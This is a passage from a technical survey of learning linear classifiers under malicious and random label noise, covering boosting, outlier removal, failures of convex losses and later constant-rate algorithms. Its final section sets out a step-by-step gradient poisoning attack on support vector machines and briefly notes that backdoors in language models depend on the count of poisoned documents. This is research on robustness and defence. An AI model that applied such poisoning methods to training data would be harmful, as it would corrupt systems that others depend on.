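3. If the raw weights add up to less than κm, it stops and outputs the sign of the average of its rules. Otherwise it divides the raw weights by their total and calls the weak learner.

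The algorithm stops once the total raw weight falls below κm. Until then, no example has more than 1/(κm) of the weight, which is 1/κ times its starting weight of 1/m. When the algorithm stops, fewer than κm examples can still have raw weight 1, and the averaged rule is correct by a margin of more than θ on all the others.

Because of the cap, SmoothBoost can need more rounds than AdaBoost, up to about 2/(κa²) compared with order log(1/κ)/a². In the running example, with the values of κ and a that Servedio's proof uses, SmoothBoost's bound is about 13 million rounds.

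No booster can keep the weights much flatter than this. Servedio proves this with two rules and four points, much like the messages u, v, w and x in Kearns and Li's construction. The averaging rule works on these points even when a constant share of the weight is corrupted. A booster with a cap 64 times lower would therefore produce a learner that reaches error ε at noise rate 2ε. No such learner can exist, because 2ε is above the limit of ε/(1 + ε).

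### A noise rate of order εγ

If corrupted examples carry a fraction p of the weight, the clean examples contribute at least (1 − p)γ to z·w and the corrupted ones subtract at most p, so z·w ≥ (1 − p)γ − p. When p is at most γ/4, this lower bound is at least γ/2, and the averaging rule still has an advantage of γ/4.

Servedio runs SmoothBoost with κ = ε/4, so boosting can multiply the corrupted share by at most 4/ε. The weak learner then succeeds in every round if at most εγ/16 of the sample is corrupted, which is very likely when η ≤ εγ/32. In the running example, the guarantee covers up to about 3 corrupted messages in 100,000. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs 1/(εγ)² training examples, which is a million here.

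The Perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s, tolerates the same noise rate up to constants. It goes through the examples one at a time and, whenever its current weight vector misclassifies one, adds yx to the vector. Each mistake on a clean example moves the vector at least γ in the direction of w, while a mistake on a corrupted example can move it back by as much as 1. Undoing one corruption can therefore take 1/γ further mistakes. On a sequence with K corrupted examples, the Perceptron makes at most order 1/γ² + K/γ mistakes. Servedio combined this bound with a general conversion by Peter Auer and Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, which turns an algorithm that makes B extra mistakes per corruption into a PAC learner that tolerates noise at rate ε/(2B). For the Perceptron, B is of order 1/γ, so the rate is again of order εγ.

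SmoothBoost also works with other ways of measuring length, and the choice can matter more than the logarithmic factor discussed below. For example, a filter might report spam if at least five of nine telltale words occur, with each of the 10,000 words in the vocabulary coded as +1 if present and −1 if absent. After scaling to the unit ball, this rule has a margin of only 1/300, so the tolerable rate is of order ε/300. Servedio's theorem also covers a version that measures a message by its largest entry and the rule by the sum of its weights. The tolerable rate is then of order ε/9, regardless of the other 9,991 words. This version corresponds to Winnow, a relative of the Perceptron designed for problems where most features are irrelevant.

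### Removing outliers when the distribution is well behaved

Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, replaced the margin assumption with an assumption about the distribution of the inputs, which in the simplest case is uniform on the unit ball. A typical point then lies about 1/√n from the target hyperplane, and some points lie arbitrarily close to it.

On clean uniform data, the average of the vectors yx has almost the same direction as w and a length of order 1/√n. An adversary does the most damage by putting all its examples at one point, at right angles to w. This moves the average sideways by about η and tilts the hyperplane by an angle of about η√n. The error is proportional to the angle, so plain averaging tolerates a corruption rate η of order ε/√n.

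But an attack of this kind is easy to detect. In clean data, the average of (a·x)² is about 1/n in every direction a, and corrupted examples aligned with one direction raise the average in that direction. Klivans and colleagues use principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction in which data vary most. If the average of (a·x)² in that direction exceeds (10 log m)/n, they delete every example for which (a·x)² is at least that large, then repeat the search on the remaining examples. Each pass deletes at least (4m log m)/n corrupted examples and at most 6n log m clean ones, so the loss of clean examples is negligible when m is far above n².

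Some corrupted examples remain, but the bound on the average of (a·x)² limits their combined contribution to the hyperplane's normal vector to order √(η log m / n) in any direction. The clean data's contribution is of order 1/√n, so n cancels from the ratio, and the hyperplane tilts by an angle of at most order √(η log m). This keeps the error below ε for noise rates up to order ε²/log(n/ε).

The best earlier rate for uniform data was of order ε/(n log(n/ε))^(1/4). Klivans and colleagues reduced the dependence on n from a power to a logarithm, but their rate has an additional factor of ε, which lowers it. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, their rate is higher than the earlier one only above about 90 million dimensions.

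The second result of Klivans and colleagues covers all isotropic log-concave distributions. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function, and isotropic if it has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions over convex bodies qualify after rescaling. For these distributions, the average of the points yx gives only a weak rule even on clean data, so they boost it.

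Boosting raises the share of corrupted examples and distorts the distribution on which the outlier test depends. The smooth booster limits both effects by ensuring that no event becomes more than about 1/ε times as likely as before. Points far from the center are exponentially rare under a log-concave distribution, so they remain rare after reweighting. In every round, the weak learner removes outliers and then averages the remaining examples. The algorithm tolerates a corruption rate of order ε³/log²(n/ε). Klivans and colleagues knew of no earlier efficient algorithm for malicious noise under these distributions.

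### A vote among random halfspaces

Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, returned to arbitrary distributions with a margin. Smooth boosting works as long as the corrupted examples' share of the weight, which can reach order η/ε, stays well below the weak learner's advantage. The cap on the weights cannot be lowered further, so they looked for a weak learner with a larger advantage.

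They started from an idea of Maria-Florina Balcan and Avrim Blum, who had used a single halfspace in a random direction as a weak rule for clean data. In each round of boosting, Long and Servedio's weak learner does the following:

1. It draws k random directions v₁, …, v_k without looking at the data, where k is an odd number close to log₂(1/γ).
2. It forms the majority vote H of the halfspaces sign(v_j·x).
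3. It repeats the first two steps until it has a large but polynomial number of candidates.
4. It tests the candidates on examples drawn according to the booster's current weights and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

In the running example, k = 7. Half of all random directions are favourable, meaning that they make an acute angle with w. If a spam message x is at distance at least γ from the target hyperplane, the angle between w and x is at most π/2 − γ. In the plane containing w and x, a favourable direction is equally likely to point anywhere within a right angle of w. It misclassifies x if it points more than a right angle away from x, and the directions that do so span an angle equal to the one between w and x. The probability of a mistake is therefore at most (π/2 − γ)/π = 1/2 − γ/π. For γ = 0.01, a favourable halfspace classifies x correctly with probability at least 50.32%.

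A majority vote among several favourable halfspaces is right more often than a single one. With k voters, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 2kγ/π on average. This surplus changes the outcome only when the vote would otherwise be almost tied, which happens with probability of order 1/√k. Multiplying the two gives an advantage over random guessing of order γ√k. The probability of a right answer rises to 50.48% with three voters and 50.70% with seven.

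All k directions are favourable with probability 2^(−k), which is about γ in general and 1/128 for k = 7. Even then, a particular draw may do badly on the messages that currently carry the most weight, because 50.70% is an average over draws. Long and Servedio therefore use a standard averaging argument, which shows that if the average advantage is A, at least a fraction A of the draws have an advantage of A/2 or more. Both conditions hold with probability of order γ · γ√k, or slightly more than γ². At γ = 0.01, at least one draw in about 18,000 is good enough, so a computer can find one by trial and error.

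The same calculation explains why the vote has only about log(1/γ) members. Doubling the vote from 7 members to 14 would multiply the advantage by about √2 but make a fully favourable draw 128 times rarer. If the number of members, k, is a constant multiple of log(1/γ), the number of attempts remains polynomial in 1/γ, but finding a much larger vote would take more than polynomial time.

The weak learner generates its candidates without using the data, so corruption cannot make good candidates rarer. The adversary can influence only the test in step 4, where it can change a candidate's measured error by at most the corrupted examples' share of the weight. With high probability, at most a 2η fraction of the sample is corrupted. The booster, run to a training error of ε/4, gives these examples at most 8η/ε of the weight. If 8η/ε is a small enough fraction of γ√log(1/γ), the test picks a candidate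 with an advantage of order γ√log(1/γ) in every round. The algorithm therefore tolerates a corruption rate η of order εγ√log(1/γ).

The final classifier disagrees with at most ε/4 of the training sample. Even if all of those examples are clean, the classifier is right on nearly all the clean data, and with enough training examples its error on fresh messages is below ε.

### What the additional factor is worth

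When γ = 0.01, the factor √log(1/γ) is 2.1 with natural logarithms and 2.6 with base-2 logarithms. It grows very slowly as the margin shrinks, reaching only about 4 at a margin of one in a million, and Long and Servedio say that the improvement "is not large". They wanted to show that εγ, the rate that several simple methods reach, is not a barrier for fast algorithms in general, although they also proved that it is one for methods that minimise a convex surrogate loss over halfspaces.

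| Method | Assumption about clean data | Order of tolerated rate | Running example, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li's conversion | None | (ε/n) log(n/ε) | 0.01% |
| Klivans and colleagues, uniform case | Uniform on the ball | ε²/log(n/ε) | 0.09% |
| Klivans and colleagues, general case | Isotropic log-concave | ε³/log²(n/ε) | 0.0008% |
| Servedio, and the Perceptron | Margin γ | εγ | 0.1% |
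| Long and Servedio | Margin γ | εγ√log(1/γ) | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| Unlimited computing time | None | ε/(1 + ε) | 9% |

At practical margins, the constants make Servedio's earlier proven guarantee stronger than Long and Servedio's. Servedio's proof needs η ≤ εγ/32, while Long and Servedio's needs η to be below roughly εγ√log(1/γ)/10,000, which is the higher limit only for margins below about 2^(−98,700). Long and Servedio did not try to optimise their constants, and their algorithm's true tolerance may be much higher.

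The newer algorithm also lacks two useful properties of the older one. Servedio's averaging rules are linear functions, and an average of linear functions is linear, so the 2003 algorithm outputs a single halfspace. This halfspace also has a margin: at most a fraction ε/4 of the training examples are misclassified or lie within about γ/8 of the hyperplane. The 2011 algorithm outputs a vote over many smaller votes, one from each of order 1/(εγ²) rounds of boosting. In the running example, ignoring constants, there are about 100,000 of these smaller votes, each taken over seven halfspaces.

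This classifier has no guaranteed margin. Long and Servedio use MadaBoost, a smooth booster by Carlos Domingo and Osamu Watanabe. Servedio had noted that the published analysis of MadaBoost does not establish a large margin. Even a lopsided vote would not show that a message is far from the decision boundary, because the message could be very close to many of the hyperplanes. The theorem therefore limits the damage from poisoning but does not protect against small changes to test inputs.

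### Progress on the two open questions

Long and Servedio ended by posing the problems of finding an efficient algorithm that tolerates still more noise, or proving that this is computationally hard, and of reaching their rate with a single halfspace. Most later work on these problems uses the agnostic model, which has no adversary and does not assume that any halfspace fits the data. Let OPT be the smallest probability, over all halfspaces, that an example is misclassified or lies within γ of the hyperplane. A learner has approximation factor r if its error is at most r·OPT + ε.

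Results in this model carry over to malicious noise, because one can treat the examples that the best halfspace misclassifies as the work of an adversary. A learner that reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate ε/r then has an approximation factor of about r + 1. Long and Servedio's rate corresponds to a factor of order 1/(γ√log(1/γ)), or about 40 to 50 for γ = 0.01. Any proof that fast algorithms cannot achieve a smaller factor also limits the malicious noise they can tolerate.

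On the first problem, nobody appears to have found an algorithm that tolerates a higher noise rate while assuming only a margin. Birnbaum and Shwartz (2012), in *Learning Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss*, matched Long and Servedio's rate with a kernel method, which maps each input to a much longer list of features and minimises a convex loss over those features. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *The complexity of learning halfspaces using generalized linear methods*, then proved that no efficient kernel method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors, whichever kernel and convex loss it uses. When Shen (2024) compared the known algorithms in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, Long and Servedio's rate was still the best for data assumed only to have a margin, and all the higher rates required assumptions about the distribution.

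The strongest evidence that the problem is hard applies to learners that must output a halfspace. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) proves that no such learner can achieve a factor of (1/γ)^c in polynomial time, for some small constant c. The proof assumes NP ≠ RP, which is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and a conjecture about the hardness of approximation. The theorem leaves much room for improvement, since it does not rule out a factor of √(1/γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.01. For learners that may output any classifier, Daniely and colleagues cite a proof, under cryptographic assumptions, that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor of exactly 1.

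Diakonikolas and colleagues also came close to solving the second problem. Their algorithm outputs a single halfspace and estimates the average of yx that correctly labelled data would have given. If the observed average is too far off in some direction, at least one training example must have a noticeable component in that direction. The algorithm guesses such an example, guesses the correct value of the average along it, and repeats this for the remaining error. About 1/(rγ)² guesses are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm tries every combination of guesses and keeps the best halfspace, so its running time is exponential in the number of guesses.

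At Long and Servedio's approximation factor, 1/(rγ)² equals log(1/γ), and the running time is about (1/ε)^(log(1/γ)), again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is more than polynomial but far less than exponential in 1/γ. A single halfspace can thus match their rate, but whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find one is still open. With a slight modification, the guarantee of Diakonikolas and colleagues holds even when all inputs within 0.99γ of the output hyperplane are counted as errors, which provides the margin that the vote of votes lacks.

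Much less is possible without a margin. Klivans and colleagues ended their 2009 paper by challenging others to improve on Kearns and Li's conversion for halfspaces under arbitrary distributions, and wrote that even a small improvement would be very interesting. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) gives a reason to expect no large improvement. Under an unproven assumption from complexity theory, no efficient algorithm achieves any constant approximation factor for halfspaces without a margin, even if it may output other kinds of classifier. If the assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can tolerate malicious noise at a rate that is a fixed fraction of ε for every distribution. The best factor known for efficient algorithms is roughly n, so the smaller improvements that Klivans and colleagues hoped for remain possible.

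## Why minimising a convex loss fails on corrupted data, and what later algorithms changed

Support vector machines, logistic regression and many other practical learners choose a halfspace by minimising a convex surrogate loss. In the 2011 paper that introduced the vote among random halfspaces, Long and Servedio also proved that such a learner cannot guarantee error ε once the malicious noise rate reaches 16εγ, for any ε and γ up to 1/8. Smooth boosting tolerates the same rate, apart from the constant. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the guarantee fails at a noise rate of 1.6%, well below the general limit of about 9%.

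The theorem covers every loss of the form φ(y(w·x)) where φ is convex, differentiable, nonnegative and nonincreasing, with a negative slope at zero. It also holds if the learner adds a regulariser (a penalty on large weights), as long as the penalty is a sum of convex terms, one for each weight, such as its square.

### A failure with two clean points

Long and Servedio's proof needs only two dimensions. All the uncorrupted mail is spam, with 20% of it (2ε) at (0.01, 0) and 80% at (0, 1). A halfspace that puts nearly all its weight on the first coordinate classifies both points correctly with margin 0.01. When the adversary can corrupt an example, it replaces it with (1, 0) or (0, 1), chosen with equal probability and labelled as legitimate.

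The learner chooses weights w₁ and w₂, with the threshold fixed at zero. If w₁ = 0, the points (0.01, 0) and (1, 0) both have a score of zero, so φ has the same slope at each. The size of each point's contribution to the gradient with respect to w₁ is therefore proportional to its share of the data times its first coordinate.

| Training example | Label | Share of the data | Pull on w₁ at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
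| (0.01, 0) | Spam | 19.7% | 0.002 upward |
| (0, 1) | Spam | 78.7% | None |
| (1, 0) | Legitimate (corrupted) | 0.8% | 0.008 downward |
| (0, 1) | Legitimate (corrupted) | 0.8% | None |

The downward pull is four times as strong, so the loss falls as w₁ becomes negative. Because the loss is convex, its minimum also lies at a negative w₁, whatever the value of w₂. The learner then labels (0.01, 0) as legitimate and misclassifies 20% of clean mail, twice the error it was allowed. A regulariser cannot prevent this because its slope is zero at w₁ = 0, so it can move the negative weight closer to zero but cannot change its sign.

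The theorem does not quite cover the hinge loss, which has a corner, but the same calculation applies. The hinge loss is minimised at w = (−1, 1), where its average is 0.21. To give the point (0.01, 0) a score of 1, the learner would need w₁ = 100. Each corrupted copy of (1, 0) would then have a loss of 101, and the average loss would be 0.82. A learner that minimised the number of mistakes would choose the true halfspace, which disagrees with 1.6% of the training data, over w = (−1, 1), which disagrees with 20.5%.

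In a very large sample the two pulls balance at a noise rate of about 4εγ, or 0.4%. Long and Servedio use 16εγ to allow for random fluctuations in smaller samples. For samples of fewer than 1/(32εγ²) examples, or 3,125 here, they use a separate construction in many dimensions, where so few examples would not be enough even without noise. The mislabelled copies of (0, 1) ensure that a loss such as the logistic loss has a minimum. Without them, the loss would keep falling as w₂ grew.

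The theorem applies only to learners that assign one weight to each input coordinate, so it does not cover Birnbaum and Shalev-Shwartz's kernel method, which matches the higher rate of the 2011 algorithm.

### Random label errors are enough when the margin is small

Convex losses can fail even without a malicious adversary. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, a paper they first presented in 2008, studied boosters that minimise the sum of φ(y·F(x)) over the training examples, where F(x) is the weighted vote of the rules. Here φ must also approach zero for large scores. AdaBoost, with φ(z) = e^(−z), is one such booster, and so are LogitBoost and MadaBoost. For every such φ and every rate of random classification noise between 0 and 1/2, Long and Servedio found a set of four examples that a halfspace separates with a margin, but on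 which the booster gets two of the four wrong. All four are spam:

- One example is at (1, 0), far from the target hyperplane.
- One example, the "puller", is at (γ, 5γ).
- Two identical examples, the "penalizers", are at (γ, −γ).

The rule "spam if the first coordinate is positive" classifies them all correctly. Minimising the logistic loss can still go wrong, for example with 10% noise and γ = 0.01. When a tenth of an example's copies carry the wrong label, its average loss is lowest at a score of ln 9, or about 2.2. Above that score, the loss on the mislabelled copies rises by more than the loss on the correct ones falls. The example at (1, 0) therefore keeps w₁ near 2.2, which adds only about 0.02 to the scores of the other three.

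The puller and the two penalizers would also have a lower loss at higher scores, but the learner can now change their scores only through w₂. Raising w₂ by 1 adds 0.05 to the puller's score and subtracts 0.01 from each penalizer's. The loss is lowest at about w = (2.3, 18.8), where the puller scores 0.96 and the penalizers score −0.16. Without noise, nothing would limit w₁, and the learner could scale up a correct rule until the loss was nearly zero.

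The failure requires a margin that is small relative to the noise rate. On these four examples, the logistic loss fails only if γ is below about 0.057 at 10% noise, or below about 0.0085 at 1% noise. Long and Servedio therefore fix the noise rate first and then choose the margin. Their theorem shows that no convex booster of this kind can tolerate a fixed noise rate for all margins, but such boosters may tolerate a rate that shrinks with the margin.

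The 2011 theorem concerns how much noise the learner can tolerate at a margin fixed in advance. A malicious adversary can imitate random label errors, but the 2011 theorem does not follow from the 2010 theorem, which does not show that a rate of 16εγ is enough at every margin. The 2010 theorem does not follow from the 2011 theorem either, because the malicious adversary succeeds by inserting a point, (1, 0), that never occurs in the clean data, and random label errors cannot do that.

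Long and Servedio also showed that two common ways of preventing a booster from fitting noise can fail. Stopping early fails when the four examples are rotated so that the bad minimum lies along a coordinate axis, because the booster then reaches it in its first round. Limiting the sum of the absolute weights can fail too. For any limit fixed in advance, they gave a data set on which the booster errs on almost half of the examples. This last result is weaker evidence about noise than the others, because a learner with such a tight limit would make the same mistake on that data set with clean labels.

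The theorems use rules with real-valued outputs, so Long and Servedio tested yes-or-no rules by experiment. They generated 100 data sets of 4,000 examples with 21 binary features and flipped 10% of the labels. A simple majority vote over the features gets every clean example right. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost.

### A convex loss that withstands label noise

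A convex loss can escape the 2010 theorem if it is allowed to be negative. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proposed the "unhinged" loss, 1 − y(w·x), which is the hinge loss without the cut-off at zero. If s = y(w·x) is the score measured against the true label, the expected loss after random label errors at rate η is

(1 − η)(1 − s) + η(1 + s) = 1 − (1 − 2η)s

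Label noise only changes the slope of a linear loss, so the same weights minimise the loss on clean and noisy data. The very low loss of correctly labelled examples with high scores offsets the high loss of their mislabelled copies. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that, up to scaling and added constants, the linear loss is the only convex loss with a strong form of this property.

Since the loss has no lower limit, the learner must restrict the length of w. The best w then points in the direction of the average of yx. This is the averaging rule that Servedio used as a weak learner in 2003. A support vector machine with a strong enough penalty on the squared length of w finds the same direction, because the penalty keeps all scores at or below 1, where the hinge and unhinged losses are equal. Most standard convex losses give nearly the same classifier under a strong enough penalty.

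Van Rooyen and colleagues tested the unhinged loss on a version of the 2010 data set with γ = 0.5, using 800 training examples and 125 trials. With 40% of the labels flipped, the average error was 42% for the hinge loss and zero for the unhinged loss. On several standard data sets, the unhinged loss sometimes did worse at low noise but usually did better at high noise.

Robustness in this sense means only that noise does no additional harm. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) gave a clean data set on which minimising the unhinged loss misclassifies half of the examples. A quarter of the data lies at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ), all labelled spam. For γ = 0.01 the average is about (0.26, 0.24), which gives the third point a score of 0.01 × (0.26 − 0.48), or about −0.002, so that half of the data is classified as not spam. The rule "spam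 if the first coordinate is positive" again classifies every example correctly. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

The unhinged loss also fails under malicious noise. Van Rooyen and colleagues left the problem of outlying inputs for future work. In the two-dimensional example above, the pulls on w₁ are again 0.002 and 0.008, so the average of yx has a negative first coordinate and the learner again misclassifies 20% of clean mail.

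### Whether the halfspace is to blame

Another reply keeps a convex loss but changes the type of classifier. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, trace the failure in the 2010 theorem to halfspaces. Their booster, ModaBoost, minimises a convex loss but can build decision trees, nearest-neighbour rules and other classifiers as well as halfspaces. On the theorem's four examples, ModaBoost fails as predicted when it learns a halfspace, and with the square loss it can fail within two rounds. But it finds the best possible prediction at any noise rate below 1/2 if it learns a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour rule instead.

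A decision tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, and makes a separate prediction for each leaf. If the true share of spam in a leaf is p, random label errors at rate η < 1/2 change it to η + (1 − 2η)p, which is on the same side of 1/2 as p, so the majority label stays the same. A halfspace cannot adjust its predictions separately, because changing w₁ to suit one example changes the scores of all the others.

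The success on the four examples is not strong evidence by itself, because all of them are spam. A tree with a single leaf classifies them perfectly, and so does a halfspace whose threshold the learner is free to choose, as van Rooyen and colleagues point out. Adding each example's reflection through the origin, labelled as legitimate, rules out both solutions. A threshold of zero is then optimal by symmetry and the convex learner fails as before, but a tree can still succeed by splitting on the first coordinate.

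Mansour and colleagues assume that the learner trains on the whole domain, so their analysis does not cover generalisation to new data. With a finite sample, a leaf whose only training message is mislabelled will make the wrong prediction. Van Rooyen and colleagues had already noted that a rich enough class of classifiers makes convex losses robust to label noise but needs more data.

The two sides disagree more about emphasis than about the mathematics. Long and Servedio wrote in 2010 that their construction exploits the restriction to linear rules, and they pointed to boosters that tolerate random noise at any rate below 1/2. Those boosters build branching programs, which send each example through a sequence of tests. Mansour and colleagues concede that on corrupted data one cannot reasonably insist on both a linear classifier and a convex loss. Someone who wants a linear classifier because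 it is simple and easy to interpret may have to give up the convex loss. The positive results of Mansour and colleagues concern random label errors and give no protection against malicious noise.

### Removing outliers before minimising the loss

Later algorithms for malicious noise still learned a halfspace by minimising a convex loss, but changed the data on which they minimised it. *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) did this for isotropic log-concave distributions, which Klivans, Long and Servedio had studied in 2009. The paper's efficient algorithm needs no margin and raises the tolerated rate of malicious noise from roughly ε³ to order ε, within a constant factor of the general limit.

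The algorithm starts with a rough hyperplane and improves it in rounds. Each round uses only the examples in a band around the current hyperplane, reduces the weight of outliers there and minimises a hinge loss to find a better hyperplane. The band narrows with each round, which is called localisation. This removes the imbalance in the two-dimensional example, where a corrupted point 100 times as far out as the clean one had 100 times the influence.

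Localisation also explains why the tolerated corruption rate is of order ε. By the last round, the band contains only about a fraction ε of the clean data, while the adversary may have put all its corrupted examples there. The clean examples outnumber the corrupted ones by a large factor if η is a small enough multiple of ε.

### From a rate of order γ to a constant rate

*On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) showed that, under a margin condition and an assumption about the distribution, minimising the ordinary hinge loss can tolerate malicious noise at a rate of order γ, with no factor of ε. In the two-dimensional example, the adversary needed so little noise because the clean point that the learner got wrong was a small share of the data. Its pull, which is that share times the margin, was only about 2εγ. Talwar's assumption rules out such cases by ensuring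 that every group of similar clean examples is large.

For a direction w, the "pancake" of a clean example is the set of all examples whose score y(w·x) is within γ/2 of its own. The condition is that, for every direction, nearly every clean example has a pancake containing at least a fraction ρ of the clean data. If the learner gets such an example wrong, everything in its pancake also scores too low, so together these examples pull toward the target with a strength of about ργ. A corrupted example has a pull of at most 1, so the adversary needs a noise rate of order ργ to cancel this pull. For a mixture of a few log-concave distributions, ρ is a constant.

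Shen then weakened the pull of the corrupted examples. As in Klivans and colleagues' outlier removal, the starting point is that corrupted examples aligned in one direction make the data vary unusually widely in that direction. Shen's algorithm exploits this in three steps:

1. It discards examples that are abnormally far from the origin.
2. It gives each remaining example a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weighted average of (a·x)² is small in every direction a. The weights must add up to nearly the number of examples, which prevents the algorithm from ignoring most of the clean data.
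3. It minimises the weighted hinge loss over vectors of length at most 1/γ and scales the result to length 1.

The second step is a linear program, so it can be solved efficiently, and it uses the same soft outlier removal as Awasthi, Balcan and Long. Shen applies it once, without localisation. If the clean data have variance of order 1/n in each direction, the weights limit the combined pull of the corrupted examples to order √(η/n) instead of η. The clean pull is of order ργ, and γ is at least of order 1/√n, so the clean pull is larger if √η is below a constant multiple of ρ, regardless of the dimension n.

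Shen's theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The target halfspace separates all clean examples with margin γ ≥ 16 ln(2/ε)/√n.
- The inputs come from an equal mixture of at most 64 log-concave distributions.
- Each of these distributions has its mean within 2γ of the origin and a variance of at most 1/n in every direction.
- The malicious noise rate is at most 2^(−32), or about one example in 4 billion.

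Under these conditions, the algorithm finds a halfspace with error at most ε in polynomial time, for any ε below 2/3. The number of examples it needs is proportional to n, up to logarithmic factors. Shen also proves a version that requires a margin only for the means of the distributions.

The margin condition is demanding. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, it requires γ ≥ 0.48, and a margin of 0.01 would satisfy it only in 23 million or more dimensions. The constant noise rate is also so low that Servedio's 2003 guarantee of εγ/32 is higher unless εγ is below about 7 × 10^(−9). Shen made little effort to optimise the constant, but writes that this approach cannot bring it close to 1/2. It is an open question whether another efficient algorithm can.

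Zeng and Shen (2026), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, extended the method to targets that use only s of the n words. Their algorithm needs about s² log⁵ n examples, apart from factors that depend on ε and δ. For a filter that uses 10 of 10,000 words, the leading factor is 100 instead of 10,000. The assumptions about the mixture are the same, but the margin must be at least 8(ln(1/ε) + 1)/√n and the noise rate at most 2^(−28).

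To take advantage of sparsity, Zeng and Shen limit both the length of w and the sum of its absolute weights, with a limit of √s on the sum. The outlier step then has to control the variance only in directions that satisfy both limits. Finding the worst such direction is NP-hard, so they replace the problem with a semidefinite program, which is convex and efficiently solvable. They also prove that any learner needs at least on the order of s(log(1/ε) + log(n/s)) examples, even without noise. Earlier results for a restricted family of efficient algorithms suggest that the factor s² may be unavoidable for efficient learners.

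| Method | Margin needed | Assumption about the inputs | Malicious noise tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex loss on unweighted data | γ | None | At most order εγ |
| Awasthi and colleagues | None | Isotropic log-concave | Order ε |
| Talwar | Order log(1/ε)/√n | Mixture of log-concave distributions | Order γ |
| Shen | 16 ln(2/ε)/√n | Mixture of at most 64, with means near the origin | 2^(−32) |
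| Zeng and Shen, sparse targets | 8(ln(1/ε) + 1)/√n | Same as Shen | 2^(−28) |

### Why the earlier limits still hold

For very small ε, Shen's constant rate is above 16εγ and even above ε/(1 + ε). This does not contradict the earlier theorems, because each relies on an adversarially chosen distribution that Shen's assumptions exclude.

The 2011 construction puts most of the clean data at (0, 1), at distance 1 from the origin, but Shen would require the mean of that cluster to lie within 2γ of the origin, or 0.02 in the example. The misclassified cluster in the 2011 theorem also shrinks as ε decreases, whereas every component of an equal mixture of at most 64 distributions keeps at least 1/64 of the data. The theorem concerns learners that minimise the loss on the sample as received, but Shen's algorithm first examines the whole sample to choose weights.

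The four examples from 2010 violate the same condition. Their margin is always below 1/6, so the example at (1, 0) is much more than 2γ from the origin. The 2010 theorem also depends on reducing the margin after fixing the noise rate, while Shen's assumptions keep the margin large compared with the spread of each component.

Kearns and Li's limit depends on two targets that disagree only on messages with a total probability of about ε. Under Shen's assumptions, two such halfspaces cannot exist for the same distribution. Each log-concave component has positive density on a convex region, so if no data lie within γ of a hyperplane, each component lies entirely on one side of it. Two halfspaces that both satisfy the margin condition therefore agree on all of a component or disagree on all of it. If they disagree at all, they disagree on at least 1/64 of the mail, and an adversary who controls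 one example in 4 billion cannot hide a difference that large.

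## Poisoning working systems: support vector machines and language models

The theorems so far measure an adversary's strength by the corrupted fraction η. Experiments suggest that η is a sensible measure for attacks that raise a classifier's ordinary error rate, although common learners lose several times more accuracy than the best possible learner would. The success of a backdoor in a language model, however, depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

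### One bad example against a support vector machine

Long and Servedio's specially constructed data sets can defeat a support vector machine (SVM), which minimises the hinge loss with a regulariser. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, looked at how much harm an attacker could do on ordinary data. Their attacker knows the training data and the algorithm, and adds a single example with a label of its choice. It looks for the position p of this example that maximises

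L(p) = sum over validation examples (x, y) of max(0, 1 − y f_p(x))

Here f_p is the scoring function that the SVM learns when p is in its training set, and the validation examples are fresh data that the attacker has drawn for itself. L has many local peaks, so the attacker climbs towards a good one in small steps:

1. It copies an example from one class and gives it the label of the other.
2. It trains the SVM with this example included.
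3. It calculates how L would change if the example moved slightly in each direction.
4. It moves the example a short distance in the direction that raises L fastest, and returns to step 2 until L stops rising.

Step 3 does not require retraining for every direction. An SVM's solution is a weighted sum of training examples. Examples well outside the margin have weight zero, those inside it or on the wrong side have the maximum weight, and only those exactly on its edge have weights in between. If the steps are tiny enough that no example moves between these groups, the solution changes smoothly with p, and a formula gives the rate of change. The formula uses only inner products between examples, so the attack also works on SVMs with curved boundaries.

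Biggio and colleagues tried the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 100 training images of 784 pixels each. The SVM had to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8 or 4 from 0. In the runs they show, one added image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Before the attack altered its pixels, that image was just a mislabeled digit and did much less damage. The final images look like blurred mixtures of the two digits; the bottom of the 7, for example, straightens to resemble a 1. Error kept rising as the attacker added more images, though it varied a lot from run to run.

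One image in 101 is a poisoning rate of just under 1%. With enough data, an ideal learner would lose about one percentage point at that rate, but the SVM lost at least ten. Part of the difference probably comes from the hinge loss, for the reasons Long and Servedio identified. The small sample must also have contributed, because 100 images are far too few to determine a hyperplane in 784 dimensions, so a single example can shift it substantially. The result is therefore weak evidence of what 1% poisoning would do to an SVM trained on thousands of images.

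Biggio and colleagues also point out that their attacker controls the label of the added example. In a spam filter, users decide what counts as spam, so an attacker would have to write a message that users label as the attack requires. The attacker would also have to turn a list of features back into a real email, which is harder than producing an image from pixel values.

### Bounding the damage from every attack at once

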